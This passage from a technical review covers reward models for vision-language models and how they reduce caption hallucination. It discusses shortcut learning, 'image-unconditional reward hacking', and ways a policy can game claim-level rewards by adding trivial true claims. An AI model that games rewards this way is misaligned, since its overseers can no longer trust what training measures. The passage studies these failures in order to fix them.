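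A reward model could also use reconstruction, in which a program generates an image from the caption and compares it with the original. If the caption mentions water that isn't in the original, the water shows up as a difference between the two images. The comparison can also expose omissions, such as a rope missing from the generated image because the caption left it out. But the generator has to fill in everything the caption doesn't specify. It might draw the sea behind any dog on a beach, and the reward would then penalize a truthful caption for a detail the generator added.

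### The model's own likelihood or the image

Zhou and colleagues also trained with each half of their reward separately, which is the most direct comparison of a language-based signal with an image signal. They converted twelve scores from tests of general ability, question answering and hallucination so that higher is better, then averaged them.

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
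| No training | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| Own likelihood only | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Image relevance only | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Of the two halves, likelihood alone improved the smaller model slightly more, while image relevance alone improved the larger model more. Using both gave a gain far larger than the sum of the separate gains.

The likelihood score comes from the language side of the VLM, but it isn't a blind reward, because the VLM computes its probabilities with the image available. What it lacks is an outside opinion. If the reward were the logarithm of the starting model's probability, the exact solution of the training objective would be

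$$\pi^*(y\mid I,x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, this squares the odds between any two answers. Suppose a VLM has two possible captions, one of which puts the dog near the water. If that caption starts with a probability of 40%, it drops to 31%, but if it starts at 60%, it rises to 69%. Such a reward suppresses hallucinations that the VLM already gives a low probability and reinforces those it gives a high one. CLIP's image-relevance score can correct some of the high-probability mistakes, provided that CLIP doesn't make the same ones.

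The effect of the mixture becomes clearer when the weight on the image varies. Zhou and colleagues published the individual scores for three weights on the 7B model, and averaging them by the same formula allows a comparison with the two extremes:

| Weight on image relevance (λ) | Average score | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.6 | 48.8% |
| 0 | 68.5 | not reported |
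| 0.1 | 69.3 | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 70.8 | 28.2% |
| 0.9 | 72.1 | 21.0% |
| 1 | 67.5 | not reported |

The average for λ = 0.9 is slightly below the 72.4 in the previous table. The scores in that table match the published scores after five rounds of training instead of three.

Hallucination fell steadily as the weight on image relevance (λ) rose to 0.9, but removing the remaining likelihood term eliminated almost all of the gain in the average score. The relevance-only model gained about 11 points in total over the twelve scores, much less than the 28-point fall in captions containing hallucinations at λ = 0.9. So image relevance alone either removed far fewer hallucinations or damaged other abilities. A plausible reason is that the similarity score does not require a sentence to be fluent or to answer the question, while even a small likelihood term can enforce this.

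The weights are hard to interpret as proportions. In the printed formula, the image score can reach 100, while the sentence probability can't exceed 1 and is usually tiny for a 20-word sentence. The image score should then dominate even at λ = 0.1. Yet Zhou and colleagues report average rewards of only about 0.5, so their code probably rescales the scores.

The paper also offers a theoretical argument. In a simplified model where images and answers are vectors, adding the relevance score moves the preferred answer away from what the VLM would have written and towards the signal from the image. The paper proves that some amount of this shift improves accuracy if the VLM gives the image too little weight to begin with. The proof explains why the method could work for a VLM with that fault, but it is not evidence that any particular VLM has it.

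A large reduction in hallucination is also possible without CLIP. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues had LLaVA choose between pairs of its own answers and then trained it on those choices. For the 7B model, this cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 48.8% to 24.0%, close to the 21.0% with the combined reward. The gap was larger for the 13B model, at 37.0% with its own choices and 28.0% with the combined reward. The combined reward's clearest advantage was on LLaVA-Bench, where it raised the 7B model's score from 63.4 to 71.1, while training on LLaVA's own choices lowered it to 61.2.

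### Text preferences as training material

Since text preferences are easier to come by than image preferences, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *RoVRM*, use them to prepare a reward model before it learns from images. They start from LLaVA-1.5-7B and train it in three phases:

1. The model learns from UltraFeedback, a set of text preferences with no connection to images.
2. It learns from image preferences in which a caption replaces each image. The captions come from people where COCO has them, and otherwise from GPT-4o-mini.
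3. It learns from RLAIF-V, about 83,000 preferences with the actual images.

The second phase teaches the model to compare an answer with a description of a scene, a task similar to that of a caption-based reward. The third phase replaces the description with image vectors.

Only some text preferences are useful preparation, so Wang and colleagues select which pairs to train on. For each pair, they calculate the gradient, which shows how learning from that pair would change the model's weights. They compress the gradients and use optimal transport, a measure of how much work it takes to turn one set of values into another, to find pairs whose gradients are close to those of the next phase. They work backwards, choosing the caption pairs closest to the image pairs, and then the text pairs closest to the chosen caption pairs. Training on 20,000 selected text pairs worked better than training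 on 40,000.

They report that the resulting reward model lowers the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 13.2 points compared with using no reward model. They don't name the benchmark in that sentence, but the number matches the AMBER result with best-of-8 sampling, where the rate fell from 37.1% to 23.9%. The reduction is 5.1 points compared with a reward model trained only on the image preferences.

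The table shows both uses of the reward on AMBER, with hallucination rates and coverage in percent.

| Training of the reward model | Best-of-8: hallucination | Best-of-8: coverage | Reinforcement learning: hallucination | Reinforcement learning: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 37.1 | 50.3 | 37.1 | 50.3 |
| Images only | 29.0 | 50.8 | 29.1 | 49.1 |
| All three phases, selected data | 23.9 | 53.2 | 23.4 | 48.2 |
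| All three phases, random selection | 26.9 | 51.7 | 24.3 | 48.7 |
| All three phases, all data | 25.1 | 52.4 | 32.2 | 46.2 |
| No text phase | 26.7 | 51.0 | 35.0 | 44.3 |
| No caption phase | 24.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 47.5 |

With best-of-8, every version with extra text data beat the version trained only on images. Coverage also rose slightly, so the captions didn't become more truthful by naming fewer objects. The reinforcement learning results were less consistent. Training on captions and then images gave a rate of 35.0%, worse than training on images alone. Using all the text data was also worse than using none, while a random selection came within a point of the selection made by optimal transport. Either the amount of text matters a lot in reinforcement learning or results vary by several points between runs, and the published ablation has no error bars to show which.

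Text preferences could help a reward model in two quite different ways. They could improve its judgment of style, knowledge and general quality, or they could improve its ability to compare an answer with the image. The published best-of-8 results allow a rough separation. For each test, one can calculate how much of the total improvement the text and caption phases added beyond the images-only reward model:

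| Test | 7B policy | 13B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | 25% | 27% |
| AMBER, hallucination rate | 39% | 26% |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 51% | 57% |
| LLaVA-Bench, general quality | 55% | 41% |
| MM-Instruct, general quality | 27% | 20% |

Image preferences produced most of the improvement on Object HalBench and AMBER, which compare answers with annotations of the objects in each image. Text contributed about half of the improvement on MMHal-Bench, whose GPT-4 judge doesn't receive the image and may respond more to the quality of the writing. MM-Instruct is an exception to this pattern, since it measures general quality but text contributed little there. Text preparation therefore seems to help with both kinds of judgment, but the improvement on visible objects still comes mainly from image preferences.

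Staged training also helps without a separate reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained the policy itself in the same phases with DPO, its hallucination rate on AMBER fell to 17.6%, compared with 22.2% for ordinary DPO, and coverage was about a point higher. When raters compared answers produced with the two reward models, they also preferred the three-phase version, by 60 to 35 with best-of-8 and by 69 to 38 with reinforcement learning, with many ties. They judged the answers overall, so their preference doesn't isolate hallucination.

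After text training, a reward model needed only 5,000 image preferences to perform about as well as one trained on all 83,000 without text training. With no image preferences, the reward model did worse, especially in reinforcement learning, which agrees with the BaseReward results for text-only training. A reward model can learn much of what makes an answer good from text, and may then need only a few thousand image examples to start applying it to pictures.

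## Why a reward model given the image may still judge by the text

A reward model can receive the image and still base its score almost entirely on the wording. Its training only requires it to predict which answer won each comparison. If the winning answers are worded differently from the losing ones, it can predict the winner without using the image.

### Taking the image away from the reward model

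Li and colleagues, who built the blind reward model in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how far this goes. They turned InternVL2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter VLM, into reward models using three sets of preferences:

| Dataset | Training questions | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | GPT-4V compared four answers to each question |
| POVID | 16,336 | The rejected answer is a standard answer with hallucinations inserted |
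| RLHF-V | 5,265 | People corrected a model's answer |

For each dataset, they trained one model with the images and one without. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset, both with and without the images. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average |
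|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 91.4 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 90.1 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average. The last row is more troubling, because those models had the images throughout training and could have learned to depend on them, yet they lost only 2.8 points when tested without them.

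Ye and colleagues use a correction for guessing when they measure how much a VLM depends on images. They subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, *c*, before taking the ratio:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Correcting for guessing can change the ratio a lot. Their 3B model has nearly the same uncorrected ratio on BLINK, a test of visual perception, as on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse (0.83 and 0.85), but the corrected ratios are 0.27 and 0.66. For Li and colleagues' image-trained reward models, the corrected ratio is (88.5 − 50)/(91.4 − 50), or 0.93, so the models kept 93% of their advantage over guessing without seeing the images.

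### Moving to another dataset

High accuracy without images isn't necessarily a fault, because a judge can often recognise the better answer from the text if it is also better written. It becomes a problem when the judge relies on a text pattern found in only one dataset, so Li and colleagues also tested each image-aware model on the other two datasets.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
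|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy fell from 91.4% within a dataset to 68.1% across datasets. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on new POVID pairs but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V.

Models often do worse on unfamiliar data, so this fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that wording was responsible. To test that, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs that a text-only model trained on the same data judged correctly and the pairs it got wrong. The image-aware model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, with gaps from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six transfers. If the text-only model judged half the pairs correctly, an overall accuracy of 68.1% and a gap of 39.5 points would mean the image-aware model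 scored about 88% on those pairs and 48% on the rest, so the image would have been almost no help where the wording was misleading.

Some of the gap probably reflects difficulty. If a pair is mislabelled or the two answers are nearly equally good, both models may fail on it for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. But difficulty can't explain why the image mattered so little within each dataset.

The amount of training data doesn't explain the poor transfer either. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on all 79,000. The model trained on POVID averaged 53.9%, even though it had more than five times as many questions as the smaller VLFeedback set. Larger VLMs made better reward models overall, but the 2B, 4B and 8B versions all did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V. Li and colleagues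 also divided each picture into more pieces to give the model finer detail. This generally improved transfer for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but going from 6 pieces to 12 hardly reduced their dependence on shortcuts.

### Where the shortcuts come from

The POVID dataset can teach a reward model to judge by the text. Suppose the question about the beach photograph is "What colour is the umbrella?" The standard answer is "The umbrella is yellow." To make a rejected answer, a language model might write "The umbrella is red, and a cooler stands beside it." The preference is correct, since both the colour and the cooler are wrong. But the rejected answer also adds a detail nobody asked for, and Li and colleagues found that POVID's inserted hallucinations often do this. A reward model can learn to penalise unrequested details without learning to check the image for the umbrella's colour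 or a cooler.

They then slightly reworded the two answers in a POVID pair. After the change, neither the text-only model nor the image-aware model scored the correct answer higher, even though the image-aware model still had the picture. This is a single constructed example, but it shows the kind of mistake that near-perfect accuracy on POVID can hide.

The Bradley-Terry loss makes such patterns hard to unlearn. Each pair affects the model's weights in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.01 once the wording alone makes the model 99% sure of the right choice. The pair then has a fiftieth of its original effect and does little to train the model to use the image. Li and colleagues add that wording is easier to learn from, because a picture contains far more detail than a short text and little of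 that detail is relevant to any one question.

Length is the most familiar shortcut, and it works in opposite directions in these datasets. The preferred answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to prefer shorter answers would usually be wrong on RLHF-V, which may partly explain why the POVID model did so badly there. However, the text-only models stayed accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, so they had also learned subtler patterns. A preference for longer answers would not explain why the RLHF-V model chose correctly in 75% of POVID pairs.

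### Giving more weight to pairs that wording can't settle

Removing every such pattern from the data would require someone to find them all. Li and colleagues instead have a text-only model find the pairs on which wording fails. They train two copies of the same reward model side by side, one with images and one without. Each training pair then gets a weight in the image-aware model's loss:

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

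Here *L* is the image-aware model's Bradley-Terry loss on the pair and *L_t* is the text-only model's loss. Training treats the weight as a fixed number, so neither model can lower its loss by changing the weight. After training, the researchers discard the text-only copy, and the remaining model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model.

| *L* (with image) | *L_t* (text only) | Weight |
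|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

An image-aware model with a loss of 0.3 gives the right choice a probability of 74%. If the text-only model's loss is 0.1, it gives that choice 90%, so the wording is enough to identify it and the pair gets a low weight. If the text-only model's loss is 1.5, it gives the right choice only 22%. The image-aware model must then be using the picture or some other pattern, and the pair's weight is more than three times as high. When both models do badly, the label may be wrong, and the pair gets a moderate weight of 0.50. The lowest weight goes to a pair that the text-only model gets right and the image-aware model gets wrong, to discourage the image-aware model from learning the text shortcut it lacks.

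Li and colleagues also interpret the weight theoretically. If both models were trained perfectly, the average text-only loss would equal the uncertainty about the preference that remains after reading the text. If the image removes a fraction ρ of this uncertainty, the average image-aware loss is (1 − ρ) times the text-only loss, and the weight is 1/(2 − ρ). The weight is therefore 0.5 if the image removes none of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it. Weights in real training can be much lower than 0.5, as in the table, because this argument applies to averages, not single pairs.

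Reweighting raised average accuracy across datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. In all six transfers, it narrowed the accuracy gap between pairs the text-only model judged correctly and pairs it got wrong. Accuracy within a dataset fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, as expected when a model relies less on patterns that work there. Smaller versions also improved across datasets, by 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points with 4 billion.

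The method's weight can't distinguish a quirk of one dataset from a textual sign of quality that holds everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues found that text preferences improved general judgement. The method also needs some pairs that can't be judged correctly from the wording alone. The text-only model was right about 99.5% of POVID's test pairs, and if the training pairs are similar, the model would eventually get only about 80 of them wrong. Because the two models learn together, the weights also favour pairs that the text-only model is slow to learn. This is presumably why the method still helps on POVID.

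### Choosing among 64 answers

A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs matters only if it leads to better answers. Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, including MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet, which tests a range of visual skills. They used each reward model to choose one answer per question, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers. For MMHal-Bench, GPT-4o also received the images, which that benchmark's original judge did not.

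| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Every reweighted model did better than its ordinary counterpart on all three benchmarks, but on MMHal-Bench the difference was clear only for POVID, the dataset with the most obvious shortcuts. A difference of 0.04 on a test of 96 questions is about four points in total, which could come from a single answer scoring 5 instead of 1.

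The ordinary models also raised the MMHal-Bench score, by 0.17 to 0.44 points, even though the scores they gave answers depended heavily on wording. There are at least two explanations. Some shortcuts don't work in best-of-N, because all 64 answers come from the same model and none has hallucinations inserted by a different writer. The reward model's weaker ability to use the image may therefore have more influence on the choice. Alternatively, some textual patterns may predict accuracy across models. For example, an answer with fewer unrequested details has fewer opportunities to be wrong. The benchmark also gives credit for informative answers, so part of the gain may be unrelated to hallucination.

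Having a text-only reward model choose among the same 64 answers would help separate these explanations. If it did as well as the ordinary models, their gains would have come from the wording of the answers. Li and colleagues didn't run this test in the main paper or its appendices. Their results therefore show that a reward model prone to shortcuts can still be useful, but they don't show that it was useful because it used the image.

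The ordinary models were also less reliable outside MMHal-Bench. Choosing answers with the POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7 points, and choosing with the RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5. In both cases, picking an answer at random would have been better.

### The same failure in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can also rely on the text alone. The policy can lower its loss by making the preferred style of answer more likely for every image. As the odds calculation for blind rewards showed, this doesn't help it tell one image from another. Wang and colleagues call the result an "unconditional preference", and it would explain why DPO did about as well without the training images in their mDPO experiment. It also fits their finding that more preference data didn't help ordinary DPO in their tests, since additional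 pairs with the same textual patterns would mostly reinforce the same preference.

Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer can have this problem too. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports that policies trained with GRPO lost very little accuracy when researchers removed the images at test time. Policies trained with DAPO, a related algorithm, did better without them. Such results arise partly because some questions can be answered without the image. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma-3, a VLM from Google, kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions without the images, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both scored zero without images on a task built to require them.

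One remedy is to train on preferences that can't be predicted from the wording. *PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks with a measurable error. In one, the VLM locates an object by giving the coordinates of a box, and the reward is the overlap between that box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. When the VLM transcribes a page of text, the reward depends on how many characters one would have to change to correct the transcription.

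The VLM answers each question 20 times, so the good and bad answers come from the same model and have nearly the same form. Coordinates that are right for one photograph are usually wrong for another. A policy could still learn that objects tend to be near the centre, but that would help only a little. Zhu and colleagues rank all 20 answers instead of choosing one pair, and give more weight to comparisons with a larger difference in reward.

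The PerPO paper uses the term "image-unconditional reward hacking" for optimising text preferences without using the image. It compared DPO and PerPO with and without image input, and PerPO's advantage was greater with the images. This suggests that PerPO's training depended more on the images than DPO's did, though a better training method could also show its advantage mainly when the input contains enough information to answer.

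Locating objects improved substantially. The share of boxes LLaVA-1.5-7B placed correctly on RefCOCO, a test of finding described objects, rose from 50.0% to 60.6% with DPO and 63.8% with PerPO. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct boxes, with no reward at all, already reached 59.4%, so preferences based on the overlap added only 1.2 points with DPO and 4.4 with PerPO. They mattered more for LLaVA-OneVision, a stronger VLM, which gained 1.1 points from fine-tuning, 5.9 from DPO and 8.6 from PerPO. The effect on hallucination was small and inconsistent:

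| Starting VLM | Answers with a hallucination on MMHal-Bench, before | After DPO | After PerPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54% | 62% | 57% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 48% | 49% | 46% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 41% | 39% | 37% |

One percentage point is about one answer on this benchmark. PerPO always did better than DPO, but LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated more after PerPO training than before it. POPE scores rose by at most half a point. A policy can learn to locate objects more precisely and still describe objects that aren't in the image when it generates free-form text.

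### Pairs that differ only in the image

Wang and colleagues address the problem from the other side, with their added pairs in which only the image differs. The loss on such a pair is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid I',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I',x)}\right)$$

Here *I* is the original image and *I′* is a degraded version. For Bunny, the smaller of their two VLMs, these pairs contributed more than the other addition to DPO, an anchor that keeps the preferred answers from becoming less likely:

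| Training | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image pairs | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three | 42% | 27.0% |

Among the degraded images, crops that kept less than a fifth of the original gave the best results. Crops that kept between 20% and 50% gave a hallucination rate of 33.7% on Object HalBench, and unrelated images gave 40.7%, about the same as using no image pairs. Recognising that a description of a beach doesn't match a photograph of a kitchen requires only a rough impression of the scene. A crop of the beach photograph still resembles the right scene but lacks much of the evidence for the description, so the policy has to use more of the visual detail.

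But a reward model can depend on the image without checking claims against it. Suppose a separate reward model learned these pairs by scoring only the wording and adding a bonus when the photograph is complete. It would always prefer the original image, yet it would still rank any two answers to that image by wording alone. DPO's implicit reward can't do quite this, because the probabilities of all answers to an image must sum to one. A model trained with DPO could still learn to write in the preferred style when the picture is complete and in another style when it is cropped. A pair in which the two images differ only in whether the dog is near water would test the claim much more directly, but someone would have to find or make such pictures.

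The results suggest that Bunny learned to use the image in at least one situation. MMHal-Bench has 12 questions with a false premise, such as asking about an object that isn't there. Bunny's average score on these was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after ordinary DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. These questions account for about half of mDPO's overall gain over DPO. The score for questions about attributes such as colour and shape fell from 3.92 to 3.08, so the improvement did not extend to them. There are just 12 questions of each kind, so only the larger changes mean much.

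After mDPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 34.7% to 24.5% and its coverage rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, whereas Bunny lost coverage. Experts who compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench preferred the mDPO version or found the two equal in 89% of cases, and preferred the DPO version in the rest.

### Rewarding certainty that comes from the image

A comparison with and without the image can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. *VES-RFT* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the policy according to how much more certain it is with the image than without it. It combines this with a reward for naming the correct objects and trains the policy with GRPO.

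For a yes/no question, the calculation uses the probability of each answer at the first word. *Supplementary Materials for VES-RFT* describes how the program adds up the probabilities of words such as "yes" and "correct" and does the same for "no" and "incorrect". It repeats this with an empty image. The uncertainty of each result is its entropy, which for two options is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Papernotes' *VES-RFT*, an online summary of the paper, gives the sensitivity reward as the drop in entropy, or zero if the entropy rises:

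$$r_{\text{sens}} = \max\big(0,\; H(\text{answer}\mid x) - H(\text{answer}\mid I,x)\big)$$

Suppose the question is whether the beach photograph contains a surfboard, and it doesn't. With natural logarithms and equal weight for both rewards, as in the experiments, the rewards for the more likely answer would be:

| "Yes" without the image | "Yes" with the image | Sensitivity reward | Correctness reward | Total |
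|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.35 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 5% | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the second case, the image makes the policy more certain of a false answer, yet the sensitivity reward is higher than in the first, so the method also needs the correctness reward. Entropy for two options never exceeds 0.69, so a wrong answer can't receive a higher total reward than a right one.

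The sensitivity reward is zero in the third case, although no other case shows a stronger effect of the image. From the text alone, the policy would have confidently predicted a surfboard on the beach. The image completely reversed that prediction but left the policy exactly as certain as before, so the entropy did not drop. A measure of how far the probabilities moved, such as the KL divergence, would be large here. The entropy drop matches the information that the image provides only on average over many images. This weakness matters because confident guesses from the text are a common source of hallucination.

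If the code follows the published description, the sensitivity reward provides no training signal on yes/no questions under GRPO. The program calculates both entropies before the policy writes anything, so every answer in a group gets the same sensitivity reward, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. For captions, the reward can vary within a group because the method in the supplement estimates each object's probability from the words of the sampled caption.

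The correctness reward for captions is one minus CHAIR_i minus CHAIR_s, with negative values set to zero. For a single caption, CHAIR_s is 1 if any object is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, so the reward is 1 for a caption with no hallucinated objects and 0 for every other caption. The reward doesn't penalise omissions, and it depends on COCO's object labels rather than on the image itself.

Hou and colleagues report that training reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object by 12.8 percentage points and raised accuracy on POPE by 4.9. Papernotes lists the results with each reward removed:

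| Rewards used | Captions with a hallucinated object | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.6% | 82.0% |
| Sensitivity only | 51.0% | 84.9% |
| Correctness only | 47.6% | 86.0% |
| Both | 42.8% | 87.0% |

The sensitivity reward reduced hallucination in captions by almost five points with or without the correctness reward, so the two seem to have separate effects. The object labels contributed more. On POPE, adding the sensitivity reward to the correctness reward gained only one point, as one might expect if it has no direct effect on yes/no questions. But the sensitivity reward alone gained almost three points, so either training on captions carries over to these questions or the code differs from the description. Coverage on AMBER fell only from 51.6% to 50.6%, even though neither reward directly encourages complete captions.

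The supplement also reports tests on blurred and partly covered images, which lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE by 11.8 points before training and 11.1 points after it. The trained model was still more accurate than the original, but if training had made it depend much more heavily on the image, the damage might have lowered its accuracy by more than it lowered the original's.

Contrasts of this kind work less well once a model has written a long chain of reasoning. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), which studies models that take video and sound, considered a reward for answers that change when a program swaps the relevant input and stay the same when it swaps the other. A check before training showed that every sampled response would have earned zero. The model's final answer depended far more on the text it had already written than on the video or sound. If the reasoning already mentions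 a surfboard, replacing the photograph at the end will probably not change the conclusion. A reward therefore has to test the image's influence where the model first makes the claim.

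## Checking single claims against the image

A claim-level reward checks each statement in an answer separately, with the image available.

### From a caption to a set of verdicts

A caption of the beach photograph might read, "A brown dog lies under a yellow umbrella near the water." A language model splits the caption into atomic claims, each containing a single fact. A VLM then checks the claims against the image.

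| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| There is a dog. | True |
| The dog is brown. | True |
| There is an umbrella. | True |
| The umbrella is yellow. | True |
| The dog is under the umbrella. | True |
| The dog is near water. | False |

The simplest reward is the caption's precision, as the VLM judges it:

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v(I, c_k)$$

Here *c_k* is one of the *K* claims, and *v* is 1 if the VLM accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The caption scores 5/6, or 0.83. Deleting "near the water" raises the score to 1, and calling the umbrella red lowers it to 4/6.

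The score also depends on how the language model splits the caption. If it leaves "a brown dog lies under a yellow umbrella" as one claim, the same caption scores only 1/2. A policy can exploit the split by adding statements that are hard to get wrong, such as that the dog has fur and four legs. Adding those two claims raises the score to 7/8, even though the caption still wrongly places the dog near the water.

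A program can also keep the verdicts separate instead of averaging them. A process reward model, for example, scores each step of reasoning separately. If one step misreads a diagram, the model can lower that step's score without lowering the scores of the correct algebra that follows.

RLAIF-V (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which supplied preference data for several of the earlier experiments, used claim checking to prepare pairs for DPO. A program turned each claim in a response into a yes/no question and gave it to an openly available VLM with the image. In each pair, the response with fewer rejected claims became the preferred one. The newer methods below run the checks during reinforcement learning, on captions the policy has just written.

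### Letting a reference caption suggest what to check

Checking only the claims in a caption can't reveal that the caption left out the rope. *ClaimDiff-RL* addresses this with a reference caption. Its judge, Gemini-3-Pro, receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference that Gemini wrote earlier. The judge lists the differences between the two captions and uses the image to decide which caption is right about each one.

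Suppose the reference is "A dog lies under a yellow umbrella on a beach, with a rope on the right." The judge might list three differences. With the default weights, a medium error such as an omission has a weight of 1.25, and a severe error such as an invented detail has a weight of 1.6.

| Difference | Error in the policy's caption | Error in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Near the water, or on a beach | Invented water (1.6) | None |
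| Rope | Omission (1.25) | None |
| Dog's colour | None | Omission (1.25) |

One version of the reward counts only the policy's errors. It divides their total weight by the largest possible total, which is 1.6 times the number of differences, and subtracts the result from one. The caption scores 1 − 2.85/4.8, or 0.41. The relative version compares the policy's errors with those of the reference and gives 0.33. A score of 0.5 would mean the two captions were equally good. If the policy replaces "near the water" with "on a beach", the scores rise to 0.61 and 0.50.

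The first version also rewards details that the reference lacks. Without the word "brown", only two differences would remain, both errors by the policy, and the score would fall from 0.41 to 0.11. Rewarding extra details discourages very short captions, but it also lets a policy offset a serious error with several true but trivial details.

The best evidence for checking differences separately comes from *ClaimDiff-RL*, which compared its rewards with a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole caption. Only the reward changed, while the starting 32-billion-parameter captioner, the images and the judge stayed the same. The table gives average F1 over nine kinds of detail on a public captioning benchmark.

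| Reward | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None (starting captioner) | 69.5 |
| One score, judge has image only | 65.8 |
| One score, judge has image and reference | 67.9 |
| Differences, policy's errors only | 69.3 |
| Differences, relative to the reference | 71.5 |

Both single scores made the captions worse on this test, even though the judge had the image. The relative reward improved them, raising object counting from 44.1 to 49.8 and spatial relations from 57.9 to 64.2.

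Separate verdicts also let the builders trade coverage for precision by changing how much each type of error counts. On 160 images with human captions, equal weights for all errors led to 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts per caption. The default weights led to 1.60 and 0.76. Weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 for minor, medium and severe errors led to 1.32 and 0.92. Each change reduced hallucinations but increased omissions.

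*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division of labour with a weaker reference caption, which the untrained policy writes. A frozen VLM receives the image and both captions, lists omissions and contradictions, and checks them against the image. It then scores correctness, completeness and text quality from 0 to 10, with weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. The listed problems guide these scores but don't enter the reward individually.

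They argue mathematically that an incomplete reference is enough. Suppose an image has *N* facts and the reference contains *m* of them. If a caption has *e* errors, each falling on a different randomly chosen fact, the probability that the reference exposes none of them is

$$P = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

If the reference contains 20 of 50 facts, three errors all go undetected 21% of the time, and if it contains only 10, they do so 50% of the time. With either reference, a caption with fewer errors is still more likely to pass, so the best caption has none. Lu and colleagues conclude that a weak reference slows learning but does not change the end result.

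The argument depends on the errors being random. "Near the water" adds an object instead of misstating a fact in the image, so a reference that never mentions water may not contradict it. When the starting model writes the reference, its mistakes probably resemble the policy's. The reward model is instructed to look for objects that aren't there, so it may flag the water anyway, but the formula doesn't describe that case.

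### Taking away the image or the reference

Lu and colleagues retrained their 8-billion-parameter captioner with parts of the reward missing. CapMAS and DecapBench are two captioning benchmarks.

| Reward | CapMAS: factuality | CapMAS: coverage | DecapBench: precision | DecapBench: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.25 | 71.30 | 82.73 | 55.61 |
| Full reward | 81.48 | 73.95 | 87.80 | 58.83 |
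| Without the image | 81.37 | 73.77 | 86.87 | 56.45 |
| Without the reference | 76.27 | 70.24 | 85.80 | 53.24 |
| Without the correctness score | 76.03 | 73.34 | 86.96 | 58.64 |

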